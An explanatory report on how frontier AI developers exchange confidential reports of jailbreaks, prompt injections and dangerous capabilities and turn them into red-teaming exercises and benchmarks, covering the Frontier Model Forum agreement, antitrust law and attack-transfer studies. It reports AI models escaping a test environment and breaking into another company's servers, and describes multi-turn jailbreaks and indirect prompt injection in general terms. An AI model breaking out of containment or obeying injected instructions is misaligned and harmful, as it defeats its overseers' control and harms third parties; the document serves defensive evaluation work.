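# Using shared threat information to design red-teaming and safety benchmarks for frontier AI models

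## What frontier AI developers share and how their models are tested

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies compete, but attackers target more than one company's models. Since March 2025, six developers have had an agreement to exchange confidential reports of weaknesses, attacks and dangerous capabilities. A developer that receives such a report can use it to repair its own model and to test that model, usually with a red-teaming exercise or an automated benchmark. In a red-teaming exercise, skilled testers, human or automated, act as adversaries and try to make a system fail within a limited time. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of test items that software runs and grades, so the developer can repeat the test and compare results.

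In a hypothetical case, company A discovers a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should withhold. This one spreads a forbidden request over a long conversation so that no single message looks alarming. A's engineers try it 200 times on their own model and succeed 60 times (the numbers are invented). They send company B a report describing the weakness, with the 200 conversations attached.

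B can give the write-up to a team of testers and ask them to find out in two weeks whether its own model has the same weakness as A's or a similar one. The testers will modify attacks that nearly work and may find one that A never tried. Or B can turn the conversations into benchmark items, each with a rule for grading the model's reply, and run them on every new version of its model. Each run costs little and gives B a score to track from month to month, but the score only covers the forms of the weakness that A wrote down.

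### The Frontier Model Forum and its agreement

The agreement belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In June 2026, its executive director told a US House subcommittee that these six were still the members and that all of them were party to the agreement (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

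The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, describes a voluntary arrangement that took about a year to draw up. Much of that year was spent on legal work, because competitors that share technical information risk breaking antitrust law and each has intellectual property to protect. Some legal uncertainty remains, and Meserole asked in his testimony for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

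A report qualifies if it fits one of three categories. The first is vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, meaning anything that compromises the safety, security or intended function of a frontier model. Examples include A's jailbreak and data poisoning, where someone plants material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves.

The second category, threats, covers attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. The Forum's examples are threat actors, attack vectors and cyber-threat indicators, so a developer might share the methods and network addresses of a group that had tried to break into its systems. The third category, capabilities of concern, covers model abilities that could lead to large-scale harm. The Forum's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.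 A developer would use this category to report that its new model could carry out an entire network intrusion without human help.

As published, the second category covers attacks on AI models, which is narrower than the everyday sense of "threat". A ransomware gang that uses a model through an ordinary paid account to attack a hospital is not obviously attacking the model. A report on that gang might have to go under one of the other two categories, either as the jailbreak the gang used or as the capability its work revealed. This matters for testing because records of real misuse are among the best guides to what a test should contain.

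The Forum says it deliberately kept the scope small so that reports go to teams already working on the problems they describe. The agreement also limits those teams to nine uses of the reports, one of which is safety and security evaluations, including benchmarks and red-teaming.

### What the members have exchanged

The fullest public account is the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026. It reports that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols. A repository is much more useful to a test designer than a single report of one weakness with perhaps a handful of examples, because it can supply enough items for a benchmark and enough variety to show which attacks resemble each other. The update also mentions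 sharing "artifacts" related to jailbreaks, which suggests that members can send each other the attack material itself as well as descriptions of it.

The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources for dual-use prompts, which are requests that a legitimate user and an attacker might both make, such as a question about how a particular piece of malware works. These resources include guidance on how models should answer and datasets for evaluating them. This is the clearest public evidence that information shared under the agreement has already fed into evaluations, but it is thin. The Forum was describing its own programme, and it did not give the number of reports, the size of the datasets or any result from running them. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) added that the exchange had led to concrete safety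 and security improvements at member companies, but gave no example.

In February the Forum promised to say more about the dual-use resources later in the year. It also planned to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. There was no public sign of progress on either plan by 10 September 2026. The May document describes the expansion as still in progress, and on that September date the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed no new members, no later update on sharing and nothing on the datasets. The closest entry was a July brief on running CBRN and cyber evaluations in several languages.

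That silence is weak evidence about the datasets, since the Forum has said it wants to circulate some tools privately because publishing them would be an information hazard (true information whose spread could help someone do serious harm). The Forum could also run a pilot with outside companies without announcing it. But as far as the public record shows, developers such as xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek are outside the arrangement, so information about an attack that first appears on one of their models can enter it only if a member happens to notice the attack.

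### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May document separates "information sharing" from two related activities, though people often use the term loosely for any case in which a company tells someone that something went wrong. A recent case helps to show why the document separates them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

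Incident response in a case like this means stopping the models, fixing the vulnerability and helping the victim recover. It happens in real time, mostly inside the affected companies. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government authority that a qualifying event has occurred, usually because a law or an order requires it. Information sharing would mean telling other developers which assumption about the test environment had failed, so that they could check their own. It is continuous, goes in several directions and does not require an incident. A's jailbreak report is information sharing even if no customer ever used the jailbreak.

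The Forum argues that sharing between companies should stay separate from mandatory reporting to regulators. It reasons that if passing a finding to a competitor could trigger a legal duty to report it, companies will share less, and will stop sharing near misses and early warnings first. The Forum's members have an interest in this conclusion because they would bear any reporting duty. The argument is still plausible for minor findings, which make up most of what a test designer wants, but it is a less persuasive case for keeping the reporting of serious incidents voluntary. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, from November 2026, notes that AI companies often disclosed this year's agent breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. It also reports that the task force discussed national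 standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information.

### Other channels

Some threat information is public. Google and Anthropic publish reports on criminals and state-linked hackers who have misused AI models, and Meserole relied on both companies' reports in his testimony. Outside researchers also find flaws. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that these researchers lack legal protection and that nobody runs a system for sending their findings to every affected developer.

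The US government has proposed a channel of its own. American industries commonly exchange security warnings through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one devoted to AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the job to three bodies: the Department of Homeland Security, the national cyber director's office at the White House, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. Progress has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, as Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported. (A private body in Florida launched under the name AI-ISAC in October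 2025. It is a different organisation.)

Sources disagree about whether the government should build the center. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend it so that frontier developers and national security agencies can exchange threat intelligence. Their main worry is that a state could secretly tamper with a model during its development, and intelligence agencies may well see signs of this that no company would. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centers instead, and Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting again. Both represent organisations that already run a channel, but they have a point about speed. CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntary sharing of AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities in January 2025, six months before the Action Plan, and companies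 can use it now.

The White House's Gold Eagle clearinghouse opened in July 2026. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the clearinghouse coordinates the discovery and repair of bugs that AI models have found in ordinary software. Gold Eagle does not handle jailbreaks, which are weaknesses in the AI models themselves.

The proposal most directly relevant to testing is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia launched six days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for comment on 4 August. Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses to SAFE in confidence. SAFE would notify anyone else affected, look for safeguards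 that fail in the same way across many reports, and publish recommendations. It could also publish reusable tests where appropriate.

The evidence that SAFE might ask organisations to preserve is close to what someone would need to rebuild a failure as a test. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists prompts, logs, records of the tools an agent used, and the versions of the model and its safeguards. Near misses would be especially valuable. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out that nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails, though other organisations running similar agents could learn from them.

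SAFE was still a draft in early September, when the Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation, and it is unclear how much it would require of participants. The Linux Foundation compares it to NASA's voluntary, confidential aviation reporting system, while Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a framework that would require participants to disclose certain mishaps. Membership is a larger problem. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) found in October that the Alliance did not include Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, four of the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum. The other two, Microsoft and Amazon, have contributed code to the Alliance, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Alliance might one day publish its tests, but it lacks most of the leading developers,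 and the Forum, which includes them, keeps its material private.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among those absent from SAFE. They are planning a standards body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which has no connection with SAFE despite the similar name. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

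### Kinds of test

Red-teaming and benchmarking are methods. A developer also has to decide what it wants to find out, and here there are two main questions. A capability evaluation asks what a model is able to do, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. A safeguard evaluation asks how well refusals, filters and monitoring prevent people from misusing it. Either method can serve either question, which gives four combinations:

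| | Capability evaluation | Safeguard evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated benchmark** | Software sets the model a fixed list of hacking tasks and records which ones it solves | Software replays A's 200 conversations against each new version of B's model |
| **Red-teaming exercise** | Specialists work with an unrestricted model for a week to see how far it can take an intrusion | Testers start from A's write-up and try to get forbidden help out of the finished product |

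Benchmarks are better for comparison. Their tasks stay the same, so researchers can test two models against each other or follow one developer's models over several years. But models eventually complete every task, and the benchmark then can't measure further improvement. Meserole gave the example of CyBench, a widely used set of hacking tasks that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete in full. He said many public cyber benchmarks are close to the same point.

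Red-teaming is better at finding problems that nobody has listed in advance. Testers can follow a hunch, combine two weak attacks into a strong one, or notice that the model fails in a way the brief didn't cover. But the results depend heavily on who the testers were, how long they had and what access they had to the system. If B's team finds nothing in two weeks, B has learned only that this team could not break the model in that time, and a better team might have succeeded.

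Developers need to assess a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards because a low score can have two causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developer B's model gives harmful help on 2 of 100 test requests. The safeguards may have blocked the other 98, or the model may not have known enough to help with them. In the second case, the safeguards haven't really been tested and may fail once B trains a more knowledgeable model. To find out which explanation is right, B can run the same requests with the safeguards off. If the model now gives harmful help on 70 of them, the safeguards prevented most of the harmful help in the first test. If it still does so on only 2, the first test provided very little evidence about whether the safeguards work.

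Capability evaluations are therefore the better guide to how much damage could follow if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model, while safeguard evaluations are the better guide to what an attacker can get from the product today. The Forum's categories roughly follow this division. A report of a vulnerability will usually lead to a safeguard evaluation, since it describes a way past the safeguards, and a report of a capability of concern will usually lead B to check whether its own model can do the same. Reports of threats are harder to place because they often describe the attacker more than the model. A test designer is likely to use them for the threat model, which is a stated account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help them.

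Some questions call for an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. This comes closer to what a government wants to know, which is how much the model would help a novice with bad intentions. Meserole told Congress that no single method captures a model's cyber capabilities, and that the choice among benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift studies and expert-led exercises should depend on the threat model.

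## What shared information may be used for

A member of the Frontier Model Forum that receives a report from a rival may use it only for certain purposes. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum listed nine of them, which it calls covered uses:

| Covered use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of threats and build up intelligence on attackers |
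| Safe development of models | Shape safety-specific development, for example by generating synthetic data to fine-tune a model against known safety gaps |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design and run safety and security evaluations |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research on AI safety and make independent evaluations possible |
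| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection | Get better at spotting anomalous behaviour, unauthorized access and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

Almost every entry comes with a restriction such as "solely for safety and security purposes". The entry on safety research is the loosest, since its only condition is that the research promote responsible development.

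The entry on model evaluations covers "automated benchmarks and red-teaming exercises", but only for "identifying and mitigating safety- and security-relevant risks". It covers anything that informs an evaluation, so company B can replay company A's conversations or write its own test from A's description. Benchmarks and red-teaming are examples, so an uplift study would presumably qualify too. The entry doesn't specify whose model B may test, whereas the entry on vulnerability assessments covers only an organisation's own systems. B could therefore probably run a shared attack on a model it buys from another company, as long as it wanted to find and reduce a risk.

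It is hard to be more certain because the Forum appears to have published only this summary. The text of the agreement was not on its *FMF Information Sharing* page in June 2026 or in its online list of publications in September. Outsiders can't see how the agreement defines its terms, whether a test that B writes after reading A's report still counts as shared information, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

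### Six invented cases

Suppose B has received A's jailbreak report, with its 200 conversations, and a second report warning that A's unreleased model can carry out an entire network intrusion without human help. The second report includes the hacking tasks A used to discover this.

B replays the conversations against its own filter to see which ones get through. This is clearly permitted, because the entries on model evaluations, safeguards and vulnerability assessments all cover it.

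B then trains its model on the attacks so that it learns to refuse them. This also looks permitted, because the entry on safe development mentions fine-tuning a model to close known safety gaps. However, B can no longer use the conversations it trained on as a fair test of the model.

Next, B's marketing department runs the conversations on several competitors' models and advertises that B's model is the hardest to jailbreak. The agreement excludes this use. If B had tested those models to find a risk and warn their developers, it could reasonably have argued that the entry on model evaluations applied, but the advertisement is meant to win customers.

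B's engineers notice that A's hacking tasks would make good training data for any coding model, because finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as writing a program. B may not use the tasks to improve its model's general coding ability either, since only safety-specific development is allowed. This rule would be hard to enforce, because nobody outside B could easily tell from the finished model what B had trained it on.

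B's executives also may not use what they learn from the second report about A's progress to bring their own launch forward by a month and reach the market first. But B could properly delay its launch in response to the same report while it checks whether its own model has the same ability. The executives can't forget what they have read, so B's best protection is to keep such reports with its safety staff and away from the people who set launch dates.

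Finally, B wants to publish the benchmark it built from A's conversations. It is unclear whether B may do this, because none of the nine uses mentions publication. The entry on safety research does include enabling independent evaluations, and publishing the benchmark would make those easier. But members share their reports in confidence, and the conversations could still work against models that haven't been fixed. B would have a stronger case for publishing if it wrote new items and asked A for permission.

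### What competitors may tell each other

The members must also comply with antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors can violate the law by exchanging information that helps them coordinate prices, output or product launches.

Technical threat reports carry little antitrust risk. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies had in mind threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, customers or strategic plans. A's jailbreak report is much like a threat signature. Its report on hacking ability is more sensitive, because Mondaq's analysis places discussions of model capabilities and release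 timing closer to competitively sensitive information. "Capabilities of concern" is one of the Forum's three categories, so members can't avoid this area altogether. The limits on use probably help make the exchange defensible.

In September 2026 a public argument began over whether AI companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI development and wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said he was giving his personal opinion, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers to entry, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.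 Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules behind a waiver.

OpenAI didn't think a waiver was necessary either. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks without one, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

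The two sides were partly talking about different things. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. A joint slowdown is much riskier legally, since competitors who agree to develop or release less may be restricting output. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, described AI companies as seeking a broad exemption for such a slowdown. None of the officials in this dispute argued that exchanging jailbreaks is illegal.

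By mid-November the government still seemed to have given no formal answer. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, had said in September that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", and his department was reportedly considering guidance. Developers can already ask the department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. But such guidance and letters only describe how the agencies will use their discretion, and private plaintiffs can still sue. One lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow technological progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

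The general rules are also unsettled. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 (aicentral, *The “Safety” Cartel*). They were still working on new ones in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts what the new guidelines should address. In the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026), contributors debate whether existing law is enough for safety cooperation or whether companies need clearer guidance.

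Congress could settle part of the question. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies warn each other about systems escaping human control, cyber and biological dangers, and Chinese firms' efforts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* cites a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the proposal is now part of an annual defence bill. As the press describes it, the exemption would protect A's jailbreak report if the jailbreak unlocked help with hacking or pathogens, but might not if it unlocked help with chemical or nuclear weapons, even though the Forum's agreement covers both.

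### Legal protection and the fear of exposure

The main US law that protects this kind of sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* explains that the Act applies to cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies voluntarily share with the government or each other. The Act protects companies from liability for sharing them and exempts exchanges between companies from antitrust law when the purpose is cybersecurity.

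The Act may expire soon. It was originally due to expire in September 2025, and DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that a stopgap measure keeps the liability protections in place only until 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. In early December, negotiators were discussing another stopgap to fund the government into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's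 *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). That stopgap could also extend the Act, but the talks had not concluded.

It is unsettled whether the Act covers jailbreaks. Its definition of a cyber threat indicator includes a method of defeating a security control, and a jailbreak defeats a control. But the Act defines security controls as those that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems and the information in them. That definition fits well when a jailbreak makes a customer-service agent leak private records, but poorly when one gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen, because the system and its data remain intact. The House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act, but that wouldn't settle the question unless Congress also changed what counts as an indicator.

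Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing safe harbours, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, only partly protect competitors who coordinate on safety.

Companies tend to share less when they are unsure of their protection. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. For example, A's report is a dated admission that its model gave forbidden help in 60 of 200 attempts (invented numbers), which a regulator or an injured person's lawyer could use as evidence against A. B has reason to worry too, because once it has read the report, it can no longer claim that it didn't know about the weakness.

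A company worried about how its information will be used might send nothing, or it might send a vague report that omits the success rate or the model version. Test designers need those details to reproduce the attack. The Frontier Model Forum told a government workshop in May 2026 that it tries to reassure its members by keeping its information-sharing channel out of mandatory incident reporting. Meserole also asked Congress to clarify when information that companies voluntarily give to agencies might become public.

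### Who may see the dangerous items

Even when B has a permitted purpose, it can't give every report to everyone who might find it useful, because some of the material is an information hazard. The problem is worst in capability evaluations, where a human or software grader needs a correct answer to compare with the model's. If a test asks how to make a toxic chemical or a more dangerous virus, its answer key could help someone do it. Safeguard evaluations are often easier to handle because B can score them with a list of forbidden requests and a rule for recognising a refusal, though it still has to protect the transcripts of successful attacks.

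A cyber test item that exploits a flaw in a widely used program becomes much less dangerous once users have installed a patch, so a developer may be able to share it with more people later. Hazardous biological and chemical items may have to stay restricted indefinitely, because nobody can patch human biology.

In practice, a small group of specialists writes the items, holds the answers and runs the tests. Other teams may see only a score. Restricting access makes mistakes in the test harder to find, because fewer people can check it.

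The US government plans to restrict one set of cyber tests even more tightly. An executive order of June 2026 creates a voluntary scheme that lets agencies examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reports that the government will use classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify, so most of the people who build a model will presumably never see the test questions.

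### Is the scope too narrow?

The Frontier Model Forum argues that its narrow scope keeps the exchange useful. If members could send each other anything about AI safety, it says, they would overwhelm one another with low-value material, and a warning might never reach the team that most needed it. Narrow limits also protect trust. A member has little reason to describe its model's worst weakness to a competitor that could use the description in an advertisement, and members that regret sharing once are unlikely to do it again.

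The limits also slow research. Suppose one of B's researchers reads A's conversations and realises that models follow their earlier instructions less reliably in long exchanges, even when no one is attacking them. A remedy would make B's model safer and also better at ordinary long tasks, an improvement B could sell. The researcher then has to ask a lawyer whether the work counts as safety research. Academics are worse off. They may never see the conversations, because the agreement restricts sharing to member companies.

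Developers outside the Forum have a similar complaint. Attackers use the same methods on these developers' models, but the developers don't get the warnings. They may also have to meet safety standards based on evidence that only their larger competitors have seen. aicentral argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether and when a competitor's model can pass it. This doesn't show that the Forum's members have abused their position, but it explains why outsiders might distrust a benchmark they can't inspect.

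There is a stronger case for limiting how shared information is used than for limiting who may receive it. Another developer could agree to the same nine uses and might contribute attacks that the six members have never seen. The main objection to admitting more developers is that a member's promise is hard to check, as the coding data example showed, so each new participant makes the arrangement depend more on trust. That is a good reason to admit outside developers gradually, as the Forum says it intends to, rather than exclude them permanently.

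### Adversarial distillation

The hardest test of the purpose limits is distillation, which means training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). The student picks up many of the teacher's abilities at much lower cost. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is about outsiders who copy a model covertly, often in breach of its developer's terms of use. For example, they may collect the model's step-by-step reasoning, or get it to explain how it grades answers, and train their own model on the results.

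The safety argument is that a copy may inherit the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. If B's model is good at finding flaws in software but refuses to attack a hospital, a copy may keep most of the skill and lose the refusal. Meserole told Congress that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI programmes, which state-linked hackers could then use against the United States. He added that when someone openly releases a distilled model, criminals can use it without any safeguards.

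B also has an obvious commercial interest. The Forum's list of common targets includes mathematical reasoning, coding and general problem-solving, which customers pay for. AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate that researchers' use of distillation is widely regarded as legitimate as long as they aren't trying to build a commercial competitor. The Forum instead judges legitimacy largely by whether the developer has given permission.

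Neither standard is a good guide to danger. A start-up that breaks B's terms of use to make a cheap model for processing invoices may cost B money, but it hardly threatens public safety. Someone who distils an openly licensed model with permission but leaves out its refusals could do far more harm.

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they would exchange information about Chinese distillation through the Forum. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes the problem as industrial espionage. Just Security, a law and policy journal, separates commercial from security interests more carefully. It acknowledges the harm to American companies but bases its case for government action mainly on keeping the extracted capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. *AI Distillation Attacks*,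 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly warns that some of the competing models Chinese companies build this way could have military uses.

It is unclear whether the nine covered uses apply to this exchange. If they do, B may use A's description of suspicious accounts to test whether its own monitoring would have caught them. B may also ask a red team to try to extract its model's hidden reasoning. B may not use A's information to identify and cut off customers who are building rival products. If A and B agreed to refuse the same customer, they could also face an antitrust claim. Honest mistakes are likely even when B follows the rules, because every method on the Frontier Model Forum's list also has harmless uses, as the Forum admits. For example, someone who asks a model to explain its grading may only want to check the grades.

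B would probably object even to a copy of its model that kept every safeguard, since the copy would still take some of its customers. B will nearly always have both commercial and safety motives, so a rule that required purely safety-minded intentions would exclude almost everything. It makes more sense to look at what B measures. If B trains a student model as an experiment and measures how much hacking skill it picks up and how many refusals survive, the result helps B identify a security risk. An experiment that measures only how well the student does office work is research on a competitor.

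Current law doesn't help B much in drawing this line. Meserole told Congress that more guidance on adversarial distillation would be "especially valuable", which suggests that even the Forum is unsure what its members may share about it.

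## Checking a shared report before building a test on it

An accurate shared report can still be a poor basis for a test. Company A's jailbreak may never have worked on company B's model, or it may be a variant of something B already tests for. B has to check this first, which security teams call triage. B confirms that the agreement permits its intended use, reproduces the attack on A's model if it can, and tries the attack on its own deployed system. It then compares the attack with known attack families (groups of attacks that exploit the same weakness) and rates its severity. After that, B can decide whether to fix something, brief a red team, add a benchmark item or do nothing.

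### What a usable report contains

B can only do this if A has written down enough. A good report on A's jailbreak might contain the following (all details are invented):

| Item | What A writes |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and the dates of the test |
| Settings | System instructions, randomness setting, reasoning switched on, normal filters running |
| Attempts | 200, each in a new conversation |
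| Successes | 60 |
| How A judged success | A language model graded every reply against a written rule, and a person checked 50 of the grades |
| Handling restrictions | Safety staff only, no publication without A's consent |

These details can change the result a lot. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5 but 12.6% of the time on the later GPT-5.4. The success rate across all the models also depended on the judging method. It was 19.6% when a language model judged the runs and 15.4% with a rule-based check.

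The number of attempts is easy to get wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which people could try an attack many times before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 12.8% of submissions but only 3.2% of attempts. If A's report gave a success rate without saying whether it was per submission or per attempt, B could misjudge the rate by a factor of four.

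### Reproducing the attack on the original model

If B tries the attack only on its own model and the attack fails, B won't know whether the model is resistant or its engineers set the attack up badly. B could find out by running the attack on A's model first, but A may have retired that version or fixed the weakness, and A's terms of use may forbid jailbreak attempts. The simplest solution is often to ask A to run the attack again and send the new transcripts.

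A may be right even if B can't reproduce the result, because a model can answer the same input differently each time. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks and found that many failed even on the model they had originally beaten. For the Claude and GPT models, at least 50% of the attacks worked again, so up to half of these confirmed successes didn't repeat. Selection is probably part of the reason, since an attack that works one time in ten looks reliable if the attacker submits only the attempt that worked. B should expect a similar drop whenever a report contains successful transcripts and no count of failures.

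B also needs a control, meaning the same task with the attack removed. *CT0* (2026), a technical report on a language model for cybersecurity, describes a replay of public attacks alongside 28 harmless versions of the same scenarios. In one harmless version, both tested models took the action that the software counted as a successful attack. Without the control, the testers would have attributed that action to the attack.

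### Transfer to another developer's model

Next B tries the attack on its own product, with the filters and system instructions that customers get. Researchers say an attack "transfers" if it works on a model other than the one it was found on. Most of the public evidence on transfer concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions that make an agent break its rules. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read.

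The largest study began as a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models working as agents in 44 simulated jobs, such as a medical clerk with access to patient records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempted attacks, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. AI judges ruled first, and human experts could review appeals.

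The researchers then took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that worked on robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses. According to *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk by Gray Swan researcher Zou, 15–50% of attacks transferred.

Dziemian and colleagues describe the successor competition, which had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. An attacker usually had to make the agent both do something harmful and hide it from the user. How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had already worked on. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded only 1% of the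 time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, highlights the same asymmetry in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

The direction of this result is more reliable than the exact figures. Only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 went into the comparison, so each percentage could easily be off by ten points or more. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. It's also uncertain how well results about hijacked agents apply to jailbreaks that extract dangerous knowledge.

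Later studies differ on how often attacks transfer between models. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) took web pages that attackers had optimised against one small model and tested them on two others. Without further tuning, the attacks succeeded 84–95% of the time, compared with 97–98% on the original model. But the researchers had selected the pages, and all three models were fairly small.

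*APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of agents that authorise payments, found much less transfer. It replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models and counted a success only if a forbidden payment went through (this excludes a final level where the agent's own instructions told it to comply). Only 83 attacks succeeded against any model, 43 of them against exactly one, and none against more than five. Attacks transferred between models far more readily when measured by whether the model requested a payment than by whether the payment was completed. This suggests that some of the disagreement between studies comes from what each counted as success.

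B therefore can't assume that A's attack will or won't work on B's model. But B can use the asymmetry to decide which reports to check first. It should promptly check a report about a model that is harder to break than its own, while a report about one that is much easier to break can usually wait. If the attack works, B should try it on its other models too.

Suppose B picks 40 of A's 200 conversations at random, runs them on its own product and succeeds with 6 (invented numbers). The attack success rate is 15%, half of what A measured, but the sample is small. A standard way to show the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which works better than simpler methods for small samples and low rates:

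(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.15), n is the number of attempts (40), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 7% to 29%. B has found a problem, but its model may be hardly more resistant than A's.

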